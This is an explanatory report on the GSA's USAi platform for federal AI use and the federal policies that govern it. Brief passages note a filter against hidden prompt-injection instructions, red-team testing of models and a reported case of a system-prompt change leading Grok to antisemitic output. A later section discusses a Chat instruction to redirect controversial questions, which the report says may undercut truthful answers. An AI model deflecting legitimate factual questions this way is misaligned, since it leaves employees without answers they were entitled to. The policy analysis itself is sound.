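# USAi and the Trump administration's federal AI policy, 2025 to 2026

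## What is USAi, and which policies bear on it?

USAi is a platform through which employees of United States federal agencies use commercial AI models. Most are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer prompts in ordinary language. The General Services Administration (GSA) built and runs the platform. GSA also manages office buildings, supplies technology services to other agencies and negotiates contracts from which the whole government can buy. When it launched USAi in August 2025, GSA said it oversaw more than $110 billion in products and services through federal contracts.

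The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office whose memoranda direct how agencies carry out the president's policy. It writes rules that GSA and the agencies using USAi must follow, but it does not operate USAi. Four documents from April and July 2025 set out how the Trump administration wanted agencies to use and buy AI, and GSA presented USAi as a way of carrying out one of them.

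### Chat, the API and Console

USAi consists of a chatbot (Chat), a programming interface (the API) that lets other software use its models, and a management dashboard (Console). In late November 2026, GSA's *API Documentation* listed 27 language models from five companies: ten each from Anthropic and OpenAI, three each from Google and xAI, and one from Meta. The selection varies by agency.

An employee who wants a summary of a long report signs in to Chat, uploads the report, picks a model and types a request. GSA's product page, *Chat*, also advertises a tool for comparing several models' answers to the same prompt. Before the model answers, Chat adds instructions known as a system prompt. GSA has published some of these instructions, which tell the model that it works for a government agency, that it is no expert in law or procurement, and that it should protect personal information. A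 few deal with political topics.

The model runs on cloud servers with federal security authorisation, and GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy* states that model vendors have no access to prompts, responses or uploaded documents. USAi records the employee's prompts and the model's responses, along with ratings, clicks and connection data. Administrators at the employee's agency can read these logs for a limited period before the system deletes them. The agency may use them for audits, for records management or to answer an inspector general. GSA wrote this policy for the free trial, so the terms for paying agencies may differ.

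Programs reach the models by a different route, the API. One use listed in GSA's AI plan is software that drafts acquisition documents. To build it, a developer obtains an API key, a secret string that identifies the caller. The program then sends a request to a fixed web address with the key, the name of a model and the messages for it, usually some standing instructions followed by the user's text. The reply contains the model's answer and a count of tokens, the fragments of words by which AI companies measure usage. In GSA's worked example, the standing instruction is to speak only pirate, the user's message is "Hello!", and the exchange uses 29 tokens, 14 for the input and 15 for the output.

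Each key allows three such calls a second. An agency can also set a weekly budget for each person, and a program that exceeds either limit gets an error code. A separate service turns text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, which developers use to build document search. Requests follow a format that OpenAI devised and much of the industry has adopted, so a developer can often switch to another company's model by changing little more than the model's name. GSA promotes this as a way for agencies to avoid depending on a single provider.

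The system prompts and safety guardrails in Chat do not carry over to the API, so a rule that GSA writes into Chat's instructions has no effect on software that an agency builds on the API. For OpenAI and xAI models, GSA has switched on a Microsoft filter that screens for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and for hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. For Google, Anthropic and Meta models, GSA adds nothing to the companies' own protections and leaves any further safeguards to whoever builds the application. An agency with an API key still needs an authority to operate (ATO), the formal security sign-off that a federal system requires, before it can put its software into service.

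According to GSA's *Console*, the Console dashboard shows managers how many people are using USAi, which topics they raise and the running cost. Managers also set roles and permissions, control API use and can define kinds of sensitive data for Console to track. FedTech (2025) adds that agencies can decide who uses which model, and can compare models on GSA's standard tests or their own. In remarks reported by MeriTalk, Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, based his main argument for USAi on its combination of the leading laboratories' models with evaluations and usage data. He said many agencies can reach only the models that one or two large cloud companies offer.

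### From GSAi to USAi

USAi grew out of GSAi, a chatbot that GSA gave its own staff in March 2025. GSAi offered models from more than one source. In FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*, Whitman explained that GSA wanted to give its entire workforce the same tools rather than buy a few licences here and there. GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* traces the later design to what the agency learned from such prototypes. Employees wanted a conversational tool and a way to build AI into their workflows, and managers wanted to see how their organisations were using it, needs that USAi's chat, API and Console match fairly closely.

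GSAi is older than all four of the policy documents, the first two of which appeared on 3 April 2025. They cannot explain why GSA built a chatbot in the first place. They may still explain why GSA opened it to the rest of the government, and what GSA added when it did. (An executive order of January 2025, which led OMB to write the April documents, does predate GSAi.)

GSA launched USAi on 14 August 2025, about three weeks after the White House published America's AI Action Plan, and named the plan in the headline of its announcement. It described USAi as a free "evaluation suite" where agencies could test models before deciding what to buy. The first models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. xAI's Grok was not included at launch, but GSA has since added three Grok models. A GSA official told FedScoop that the agency would act as a "curator of sorts" and that each model would go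 through three evaluations before release. These covered safety (for instance, whether the model produced hate speech), performance at answering questions, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail.

The launch seems to have been quick. A person familiar with the matter said that nobody had briefed the agencies' chief AI officers by the afternoon before it. Other agencies had more of a say afterwards. FedScoop reported that Whitman told a conference later in 2025 that USAi "really isn't a pure GSA play", because agencies were learning from one another what the tool should do. GSA planned a six-month trial under a memorandum of understanding with each agency, but kept access free until about September 2026, when MeriTalk noticed a fee on its website.

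### The policy documents and whom they bind

Four of the documents below came before the launch of USAi and one came after it.

- 3 April 2025: OMB issued memorandum M-25-21, on how agencies should use and govern AI.
- 3 April 2025: OMB issued memorandum M-25-22, on how agencies should buy it.
- 23 July 2025: the White House published America's AI Action Plan (the Action Plan), a national strategy that includes proposals for AI in government.
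- 23 July 2025: President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (the unbiased AI order), which requires agencies to buy only LLMs that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.
- 11 December 2025: OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, on how agencies should apply those two principles.

Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission (Donald Trump, 2025)* defines an executive order as a directive from the president to officials within the executive branch. The unbiased AI order limits what agencies may buy, but it places no direct duty on OpenAI or Google because they are outside the executive branch.

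OMB memoranda turn such orders into instructions for agencies. When OMB issued M-25-21 and M-25-22, the White House said the January order had directed the revisions. Agencies must comply with the memoranda, which affect companies through what agencies then ask of them.

The Action Plan has less force than either. It is a list of recommended actions, and even a recommendation to mandate something needs a further order, memorandum or budget before an agency must act on it. When GSA describes a product as supporting the Action Plan, it is claiming that the two share aims, and it could say the same of a product it had planned anyway.

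Only a contract clause binds a vendor directly, because the vendor agrees to it by signing. GSA now has a standard clause for AI. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its purchasing regulations, which lets contracting staff use it immediately, before formal rulemaking. The clause does not bind a company whose contract does not contain it. For the unbiased AI principles to bind a vendor, the president has to instruct the agencies, OMB has to tell them how to comply, and an agency has to write the resulting terms into a contract.

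### OneGov and FedRAMP

Agencies can also buy AI companies' products through a GSA programme called OneGov, which began in April 2025, according to GovCIO's *GSA’s OneGov Strategy Simplifies AI Buying for Agencies*. GSA negotiates one discount with a company for the whole government. Previously, each agency bargained alone, and agencies often paid different prices for the same product. In August 2026 GSA's *OneGov IT* listed 22 offers, many for ordinary office and security software. Agencies usually order from a reseller through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. Some companies sell directly to agencies, as the AI search firm Perplexity has done since GSA (2025) announced an agreement with it in November 2025. GSA lists reduced competition and disruption to small businesses among the common concerns about OneGov, and says it is phasing in the programme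 for that reason.

FedRAMP is the federal programme that authorises the security of cloud services used for government data. A service goes through one security review, and each agency can use the result when deciding whether to grant its own authority to operate, so agencies do not have to repeat one another's work. GSA's *Buy SI*, the agency's guide to purchasing AI, says that every cloud provider must have FedRAMP authorisation or be in the process of obtaining it. USAi's models run on FedRAMP-authorised infrastructure. Authorisation covers security and is not evidence that a model's answers are accurate or politically neutral.

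OpenAI's models are available by both routes, which makes them convenient for comparing the two. Prices are from late November 2026. Details of the agreements come from *Buy SI*, GSA's announcement of the ChatGPT discount and an undated OpenAI information sheet.

| | OpenAI's models inside USAi | ChatGPT Enterprise through OneGov |
|---|---|---|
| What employees use | GSA's Chat, or software built on the API | OpenAI's own product |
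| Other companies' models | Available under the same agreement | A separate purchase |
| Agreement | With GSA | With a reseller |
| Price | Platform fee plus the cost of usage | 50% discount on usage until December 2028, no platform fee |
| Eligible buyers | Federal agencies | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Security sign-off | The agency accepts GSA's | The agency arranges its own, and can build on another agency's |

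An agency may test several models in USAi and then buy the one it prefers on the ordinary federal market, or it may stay on the platform. The two routes differ legally because an agency that uses an OpenAI model inside USAi signs nothing with OpenAI. Any terms meant to bind the company must therefore be in the contracts through which GSA obtains the model.

### "Super intelligence" and (US)AI

The title of *Buy SI* uses a new federal term. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order under which agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI". According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order applies to correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to statutes. It defines the new term as whatever federal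 law already calls artificial intelligence, so the legal meaning is the same, and an "SI assistant" on a GSA page is a chatbot. AI developers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field.

The government uses the new wording inconsistently. The State Department has extended it to e-mails, speeches and job titles but kept the old wording in legal language and historical records, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). *Buy SI* still has a price table headed "Available AI Solutions and Pricing", and USAi has kept its name. From here on, "AI" stands for both terms.

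Readers may also confuse GSA's USAi with (US)AI, a Maryland company that sells what it calls an Intelligent Computing Platform. The company is separate from USAi. In October 2026 it became the first small business to sign a OneGov contract directly with GSA, and it will offer government customers discounts on software licences and pilot projects until 30 September 2028 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

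## What did the April memoranda and the Action Plan ask for, and what does USAi supply?

Together, the two April memoranda and the Action Plan ask for much of what USAi offers, though none of them mentions it. OMB and the White House wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, share tools, avoid depending on one supplier, prefer American products and test what they buy. Through a single agreement with GSA, an agency on USAi gets models from five American companies and a way to compare them. The agency must still do its own review before using a model to help decide, for example, who receives a benefit. The Action Plan also recommended bringing AI to every federal employee who could use it, which USAi has not done. Fifteen agencies were using the platform in April 2026, when it was still free.

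### Adoption and shared tools

Russell Vought, OMB's director, signed both April memoranda. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), covers nearly the whole executive branch but not AI inside national security systems. It gave every agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer and the largest agencies 180 days to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI. Agencies must also reuse the government's existing data, models, code and performance assessments, and they must share custom-built AI code with one another unless the law, a contract or a security risk prevents it.

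USAi is well suited to avoiding duplicate spending. GSA arranges the cloud hosting, security review and vendor contracts once, and other agencies use the result. The platform does less to help agencies share their own work. An agency that builds a good document search tool on the API has to share the code some other way. Whitman (2025), in *AI strategies and compliance plan*, wrote only that USAi "opens up the possibility" of agencies sharing models, lessons and data if they demand it.

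Whitman's document is GSA's response to M-25-21, dated 30 September 2025, the day the strategies were due. OMB used a template to ask each agency about its infrastructure, research and spending, among other things, and Whitman cited USAi in his answers on all three. He presented it as a place where agencies can test models before deploying them more widely, and as the system through which GSA's staff use AI. Agencies can also use USAi's usage data to judge whether paying per use would cost less than buying a licence for each employee.

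The Action Plan came closer to describing such a platform. Inside Government Contracts' *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025) lists, among the plan's measures for federal adoption, a GSA-led "AI procurement toolbox" meant to make agencies' adoption of AI models more uniform. The plan's text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, describes a system in which any agency can easily choose among several models while complying with privacy, data governance and transparency laws. Agencies should also be able to customise models and browse a catalogue of other agencies' AI uses. The plan separately recommends that all employees whose work could benefit from frontier (the most advanced) language models have access to them and training in their use.

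USAi offers a choice of models. Developers can customise them by writing standing instructions and building software around them, but the API has no function for retraining them. The features GSA advertises do not include a catalogue of other agencies' AI uses.

### Competition and the choice of models

One of the main aims of M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), is to prevent vendor lock-in, where leaving a supplier would cost so much that the customer stays whatever the price or quality. Agencies must write protections into their contracts, such as the right to move data and models elsewhere and clear terms on licensing and prices. These rules cover contracts advertised from 30 September 2025 and renewals of older contracts after that date. USAi launched about six weeks earlier, so M-25-22 may not have applied to the contracts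 behind its first models until they came up for renewal.

USAi's common request format makes it easy to change supplier, but GSA warns API users that models may respond differently to the same request. Models also differ in the files they can read. Claude Sonnet, for instance, can read a scanned page, but Llama cannot. Agencies also come to depend on GSA, which decides which models to add and remove. They probably depend on it less than they would on a single AI company, because software written for USAi's format should need few changes to run elsewhere.

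The choice of models on USAi has grown a great deal since launch. The table compares the companies whose models GSA announced at launch with the language models listed in two versions of its API documentation.

| Company | Launch, August 2025 | API, November 2025 | API, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
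| Google | Yes | Gemini (no version given) | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash |
| Meta | Yes | Llama 3.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| OpenAI | Yes | None | Ten models, including GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol |
| xAI | No | None | Grok 4, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.6 |

OpenAI's absence from the middle column may mean that its models were available only in Chat at the time. Grok joined the platform within eight months of the launch. It was missing from GSA's November 2025 API list, but Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* listed xAI among the suppliers in April 2026. Anthropic appears in every column, although GSA removed its models in 2026 and later restored them.

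In November 2025 the API was well behind the market. It offered Claude Sonnet 3.7 seven weeks after Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5. A year later the list was longer and much more current, though still uneven. All three Google models belong to Flash, its line of faster, cheaper models, and Meta's only entry dates from April 2025. An employee with access to USAi therefore does not necessarily have each company's best model, although the Action Plan's phrase "frontier language models" suggests that level of access.

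All five companies are American, which fits M-25-22's policy of buying American and making the greatest possible use of AI developed and produced in the United States, within existing law. The memorandum sets no quota and does not ban foreign products. GSA's sample request for the service that turns text into numbers for document search uses a model from Cohere, a Canadian company.

M-25-22 requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from training their commercial models on an agency's non-public inputs, or on the resulting outputs, without the agency's explicit consent. Vendors may collect and keep agency data only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it. GSA's privacy policy for the USAi trial went further than the training ban by giving model vendors no access to prompts or answers. The later GSA AI clause has its own terms on data. The cloud services that run the models do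 keep parts of recent requests for five minutes to save processing when a user sends a follow-up. According to GSA, agencies can turn this off for models on Amazon's cloud service but not for those on Microsoft's or Google's.

M-25-22 also gave GSA two tasks. By 12 July 2025, 100 days after the memorandum, GSA had to draw up a plan for publishing guides to buying AI. By 20 October, after 200 days, it had to develop an online repository where agencies could share resources such as standard contract clauses and negotiated prices. Neither task was to build a platform. GSA's public purchasing page, *Buy SI*, serves much the same purpose as OMB intended for the guides. OMB restricted the repository to executive branch agencies, so outsiders cannot inspect its contents.

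### Testing the models

Before buying an AI system, agencies must test it as far as practicable, and their contracts must let them keep testing it afterwards. For independent evaluations, M-25-22 requires agencies to use data they have chosen themselves. The data should resemble what the system will process in real use, and the vendor should not have access to it, because it could otherwise train its model to do well on the test without making it better at the job.

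The Action Plan addressed AI testing nationally as well as in government purchasing. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* lists among the plan's recommendations that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish guidelines for agencies running their own evaluations. The plan also called for test sites where organisations could try out AI systems in secure, realistic settings.

An agency can use Console to compare models on GSA's tests or its own. According to Whitman, Console records measures of performance, safety and bias, which the agency can export for an internal review or an outside audit. These results should help the agency choose a model, but they are weaker evidence that the model will do a particular job well. A general benchmark cannot show whether a model reads veterans' medical records accurately, for example, so the agency needs to test it on its own sample of records.

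Outsiders also cannot easily judge how demanding GSA's tests are. GSA advertises access to the tests on its Console page but gives no scores there or in the API documentation.

In September 2025 Whitman wrote that GSA was preparing tests with the federal cybersecurity agency and NIST's AI Safety Institute, which the government had by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The tests would measure leading models' bias and resistance to attack, and agencies could then use them inside USAi. GSA and CAISI reached an agreement on evaluation in March 2026. GSA's pages for Console and the API show no results from the agreement, so its effect on the choice of models is unclear.

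### What an agency must still do: a loan-screening tool

Suppose an agency wants a tool that reads disaster loan applications and recommends approval, rejection or review by a caseworker. A developer could build a first version on the API, but the agency would need an authority to operate, which deals mainly with security, before putting the tool into service.

The tool would also need a separate review if it counts as high-impact AI. M-25-21 defines this as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that tools for judging applications for loans and other important benefits meet the definition. The definition applies with or without human oversight, so the tool can still qualify even if a caseworker approves every decision. If the tool only put the documents in order, an official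 could argue in writing to the agency's chief AI officer that its output was not a principal basis for the decision.

The agency then has to test the tool under conditions that reflect real use. It cannot look inside a commercial model, so M-25-21 lets it query the model and study the answers. It might run several hundred past applications through the tool, compare the recommendations with the correct decisions and check whether the errors affect some groups of applicants more than others. Console could help the agency choose a model, but the agency has to supply the applications and the correct decisions.

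Before launch, the agency must also write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose and expected benefit, data quality, costs, and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.

Once the tool is in service, the agency has to train the caseworkers, monitor the results and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, rejected applicants must be able to get a timely human review and appeal, and the public must be able to send feedback. GSA similarly recommends that API users have meaningful human review before an output drives a consequential decision, and a tested way to switch the feature off quickly. The API does not yet support structured output, which forces a model to answer in a fixed format, so the program would have to check that every reply contained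 a usable recommendation.

Changing models can mean redoing much of this work. M-25-21 requires a new assessment after a significant modification, meaning a change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier tests or documents misleading, and a new model could easily qualify. USAi makes it easy to switch models, but for a high-impact use the testing may take far more work than changing the code.

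Agencies can avoid some of these duties. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt out where possible, and the agency follows the minimum practices where practicable. An experiment on USAi could meet those conditions, but it would not be exempt just because GSA called the platform a trial. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. For high-impact uses without an exemption or waiver, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the minimum practices, and they must safely stop any use that does not comply.

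GSA's examples of its own AI use suggest that USAi began with less sensitive work. The only example Whitman labelled high-impact was face matching for Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, and he listed it separately from the uses of USAi's chatbot and API.

### Uptake, funding and price

When GSA launched USAi, it said the platform was available that day to all federal agencies. Nearly eight months later, in its budget request of 3 April 2026, GSA counted 15 agencies using the service. Nextgov/FCW reported that more were on a waiting list, which suggests that GSA's limited capacity slowed growth more than a lack of interest did. The law that defines the government's largest agencies for purposes such as the AI strategies lists 24. The count of 15 does not show how many employees had accounts, and many employees at other agencies may use AI that their agencies bought directly. USAi's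 uptake is therefore a poor guide to overall federal AI use, but the platform had not by itself delivered the universal access that the Action Plan asked for.

GSA drew on the Federal Citizen Services Fund to offer USAi to agencies for free. The fund receives appropriations from Congress and payments from other agencies. In the budget request, GSA proposed to make the platform "cost-recoverable" in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, so that agencies would pay to use it. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that charging would let GSA improve the platform, invest in security and meet rising demand without relying solely on appropriations. GSA already charges for some other shared services. The part of GSA that runs USAi has struggled in the past to recover all its costs on services where the law requires it to.

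The change came a month before the fiscal year began. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports that at the start of September GSA's website gave the price as a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", and that GSA did not answer a request for details. The passthrough costs are those of the models an agency uses, which GSA passes on to the agency. In mid-October GSA announced on USAi's *Partnerships* page that the free trial had ended and that it was still setting its rates, so agencies could not yet work out from public information what USAi would cost them.

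Bracken (2026), in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, reported GSA's case for paying for the service. Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, argued that USAi spares agencies months of purchasing and security work. The technology may change before an agency finishes a long trial of its own. Palmer also said that agencies running separate pilots keep solving the same problems, whereas GSA can do "most of the boring work" once. The argument is plausible and matches M-25-21's instruction to avoid duplicate spending, but Palmer was promoting the service and offered no measured savings to compare with the fee.

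Direct purchase has since become easier. In September, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reported that OpenAI's OneGov offer had moved to charging by consumption. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that GSA and Anthropic agreed in October 2026 on a 40% discount on usage of Claude models, with no minimum purchase. Palmer said GSA was focused on passing OneGov savings on to USAi's customers. If it passed on the whole Anthropic discount, Claude usage with a list price of $1,000 would cost an agency $600 plus the platform fee through USAi. Through OneGov, the agency would pay $600 without the fee, but would have to arrange its own security approval and would get only one company's models. USAi therefore looks most attractive to an agency that wants several models or has few staff to handle purchasing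 and security.

Charging for usage also gives managers a reason to limit it, which they can do by setting weekly budgets for API users. A low budget protects an agency from a program that makes far too many requests, but it would work against the Action Plan's aim of giving AI to everyone whose work could benefit.

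## What do the unbiased AI principles require, and how do they appear in USAi?

The unbiased AI principles require federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and do not favour an ideology. OMB has applied them mainly by telling agencies which documents to request from vendors, and has not set a test that a model must pass. On USAi, the principles are most visible in the instructions GSA gives Chat, one of which repeats a phrase from the unbiased AI order.

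### From the Action Plan to the order

The Action Plan recommended that the government contract only with frontier LLM developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias" (ETO AGORA copy). It also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its guide to managing AI risks.

President Trump signed the unbiased AI order on the day the plan came out. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the official text in the Federal Register, describes DEI as a threat to reliable AI and gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

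The order tells agency heads to buy only LLMs developed in accordance with two principles:

- Truth-seeking: LLMs must be "truthful in responding to user prompts" that ask for facts or analysis. They must "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and must admit uncertainty when the reliable information has gaps or conflicts.
- Ideological neutrality: LLMs must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them.

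The last exception makes the neutrality principle partly a disclosure rule. The order told OMB to let vendors disclose ideological judgments by sharing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations and, where practicable, to avoid demanding its weights, the numbers that determine how it works.

Two of the order's three examples concern images, but its requirements cover only models that generate natural language. The order required OMB to give agencies factors for deciding whether to apply the principles to other kinds of AI and to LLMs the agencies develop themselves. OMB also had to make suitable exceptions for national security systems.

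Every LLM contract signed after OMB's guidance must require compliance with the principles. If a vendor does not fix a breach within a reasonable period, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor the decommissioning costs. The order does not define these costs, which could include removing the model and moving work to a replacement.

### What M-26-04 tells agencies to do

The order gave OMB until 20 November 2025 to write its guidance. OMB issued it three weeks late as M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo repeats the order's two principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI", which remains in the order.

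M-26-04 applies to any LLM that an agency buys, however the agency uses it. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow the memo for those systems where practicable. Agencies need not apply it to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, but they should check those models against the principles before using them. AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration is also exempt.

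An agency seeking to buy an LLM must request four things from the vendor:

1. An acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses.
2. A model, system or data card, a document that typically summarises training, known risks and test scores.
3. Resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides.
4. A way for users to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough.

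The agency then decides whether its planned use calls for more information from the vendor, as OMB suggests a chatbot for the public might. The agency can ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. It can also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, OMB expects truth-seeking to matter more than neutrality.

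The contract should specify which of these requirements are material to eligibility and payment, so that the agency can terminate it if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warns that vendors that fail to meet material requirements could also be liable under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. The firm also notes that M-26-04 does not prohibit any particular model.

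Resellers and software companies often supply models they did not develop. OMB tells agencies to take this into account, because such a vendor can provide only the information the developer is willing to share. If the vendor has added its own filters, system prompt or training, the agency can ask about those too. Contractors remain uneasy about their responsibility for other companies' models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a trade group's comment on GSA's draft clause that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

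Agencies should add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend one. This matters for USAi because GSA obtained the platform's first models before OMB issued M-26-04. GSA's API documentation lists the current models but not the contracts behind them, so it does not show which models' contracts include OMB's requirements.

By 11 March 2026, agencies had to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. The order's instruction to include decommissioning costs in contracts still applies, although the memorandum does not mention them.

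### How the Energy Department applied it

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* is a letter dated 8 May 2026 that gives the department's contracting officers a ready-made contract clause. The clause requires an AI system not to "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour. This is in one respect stricter than the order, which forbids developers from intentionally encoding judgments. A model that picked up a political slant from its training data could breach the clause even if no one intended the slant.

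Vendors must test for such bias, using pairs of prompts where feasible. For example, a tester might ask a model for one speech supporting a Republican candidate and another supporting a Democrat, then check whether it refuses one request or writes a noticeably weaker speech. Vendors must recheck compliance every year by default and must correct material, systematic bias at their own expense. If a vendor fails to fix a breach in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluations or seek to terminate the contract. The clause contains no term on decommissioning costs.

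The letter covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function, while M-26-04 also tells agencies to request information about LLMs inside other software. For now, the letter excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories, because the department found the policy hard to apply to research.

The Pentagon has left its buyers more discretion. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), a memo of 20 October 2026 calls compliance mandatory but provides templates that each part of the department can adapt to the context and risk of a purchase.

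### The instructions in Chat

GSA published parts of Chat's system prompt in its API documentation as examples for developers. The table lists the order's requirements beside the closest published instructions.

| Requirement in the order | Published instruction in Chat |
|---|---|
| Answer factual questions truthfully | Never knowingly make false statements or deceive users |
| Prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" | The same words, applied to "all responses" |
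| Acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory | None |
| Be neutral and nonpartisan | Do not prefer or recommend political views, groups, religions or companies |
| No equivalent | Quickly redirect requests on potentially controversial or polarising topics |

The instruction in the second row is so close to the order's wording that its author probably took it from the order. M-26-04 cannot be the source, because the line was already in GSA's documentation on 17 November 2025, more than three weeks before OMB issued the memorandum. The other instructions are weaker evidence of the order's influence, since even without it a cautious agency might well tell a chatbot to be honest and avoid recommending political views.

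The instruction to redirect controversial requests could work against truth-seeking. An employee might ask a factual question on a polarising topic, such as what research has found about immigration and crime. A model that changes the subject avoids taking sides but does not give the truthful answer the order calls for.

The matching line is evidence that the order influenced the design of Chat, but it does not show how the models behave. A system prompt can change a model's answers a great deal. FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025) reports that xAI's Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler responses in 2025 after its system prompt was apparently given an instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims. But a general request for objectivity may have little effect, and GSA would have to compare answers with and without the line to find out.

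Chat's instructions do not apply to the API, where developers can copy the published lines, change them or leave them out. Two agencies using the same model through USAi may therefore give it quite different instructions on political questions.

### Reporting and testing for bias

Chat users can rate an answer with a thumbs up or down and add a comment, according to USAi's *Privacy Policy*. In a privacy assessment of its own use of the platform, GSA (2026) lists feedback among the records it keeps and can report on. An employee could use the comment box to report a slanted answer, but to meet M-26-04's requirement, the agency's policy would have to designate the box for such reports and someone would have to read them. The November 2025 version of USAi's *Rules of Behavior* warns that models can produce biased information, but its reporting instructions cover only security incidents.

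Complaints may also be slow to reach anyone who can change the model. Vendors cannot see what happens on USAi, so they learn of a bad answer only if an agency or GSA tells them. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, told FedScoop that GSA cannot see the usage data of other agencies' employees either. Several agencies could so receive similar complaints about one model without anyone noticing the pattern.

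Shive also said in September 2025 that USAi shows users which models have the highest and lowest bias scores, based on NIST controls and commercial testing tools. He did not say whether the scores measure political slant, unequal treatment of demographic groups or something else. GSA's public pages for Console and the API do not include these scores or the results of its other tests, so outsiders cannot use those pages to check a model against the principles.

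### Can neutrality be measured?

The administration bases its case for the principles on the government's role as a customer. Under the order, the federal government should hesitate to regulate how private AI models work, but it must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said AI systems should reflect truth and objectivity rather than "top down ideological bias", according to Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025). On this view, the principles mainly target judgments that developers add deliberately, which are easier for them to disclose than biases a model picks up from its training data.

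Several critics doubted from the start that objectivity could serve as a purchasing standard. In FedScoop's *Vetting of ‘ideological bias’ in AI models in new Trump plan*, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the libertarian Cato Institute called objectivity philosophically elusive and said technical attempts to contain perceived bias had yet to work. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, called the standard impossible. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, suggested the government might want to control what information AI tools provide. A senior White House official had told reporters DEI was the administration's main concern, which lends some support to the worry that officials would apply the rule unevenly. OMB dropped the reference to DEI, which made the principle read more neutrally, but did not define "ideological dogmas".

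The objection to measurement is stronger for neutrality than for truth-seeking. Testers can check many factual answers against known facts, but to measure neutrality they must first decide which views deserve equal treatment. Prompt pairs work well for two candidates or two tax plans, though a model that argued equally well for and against the Earth being round would fail on truth-seeking. The tests can still catch plain favouritism, such as writing a speech for one party but refusing to write one for the other.

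M-26-04 lets agencies ask for a vendor's bias results and methods, but it gives them no common test or passing score. Two agencies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model while both following the memorandum. GSA has since moved towards a standard of effort. Will reports that GSA's contract clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and asks vendors for "reasonable efforts".

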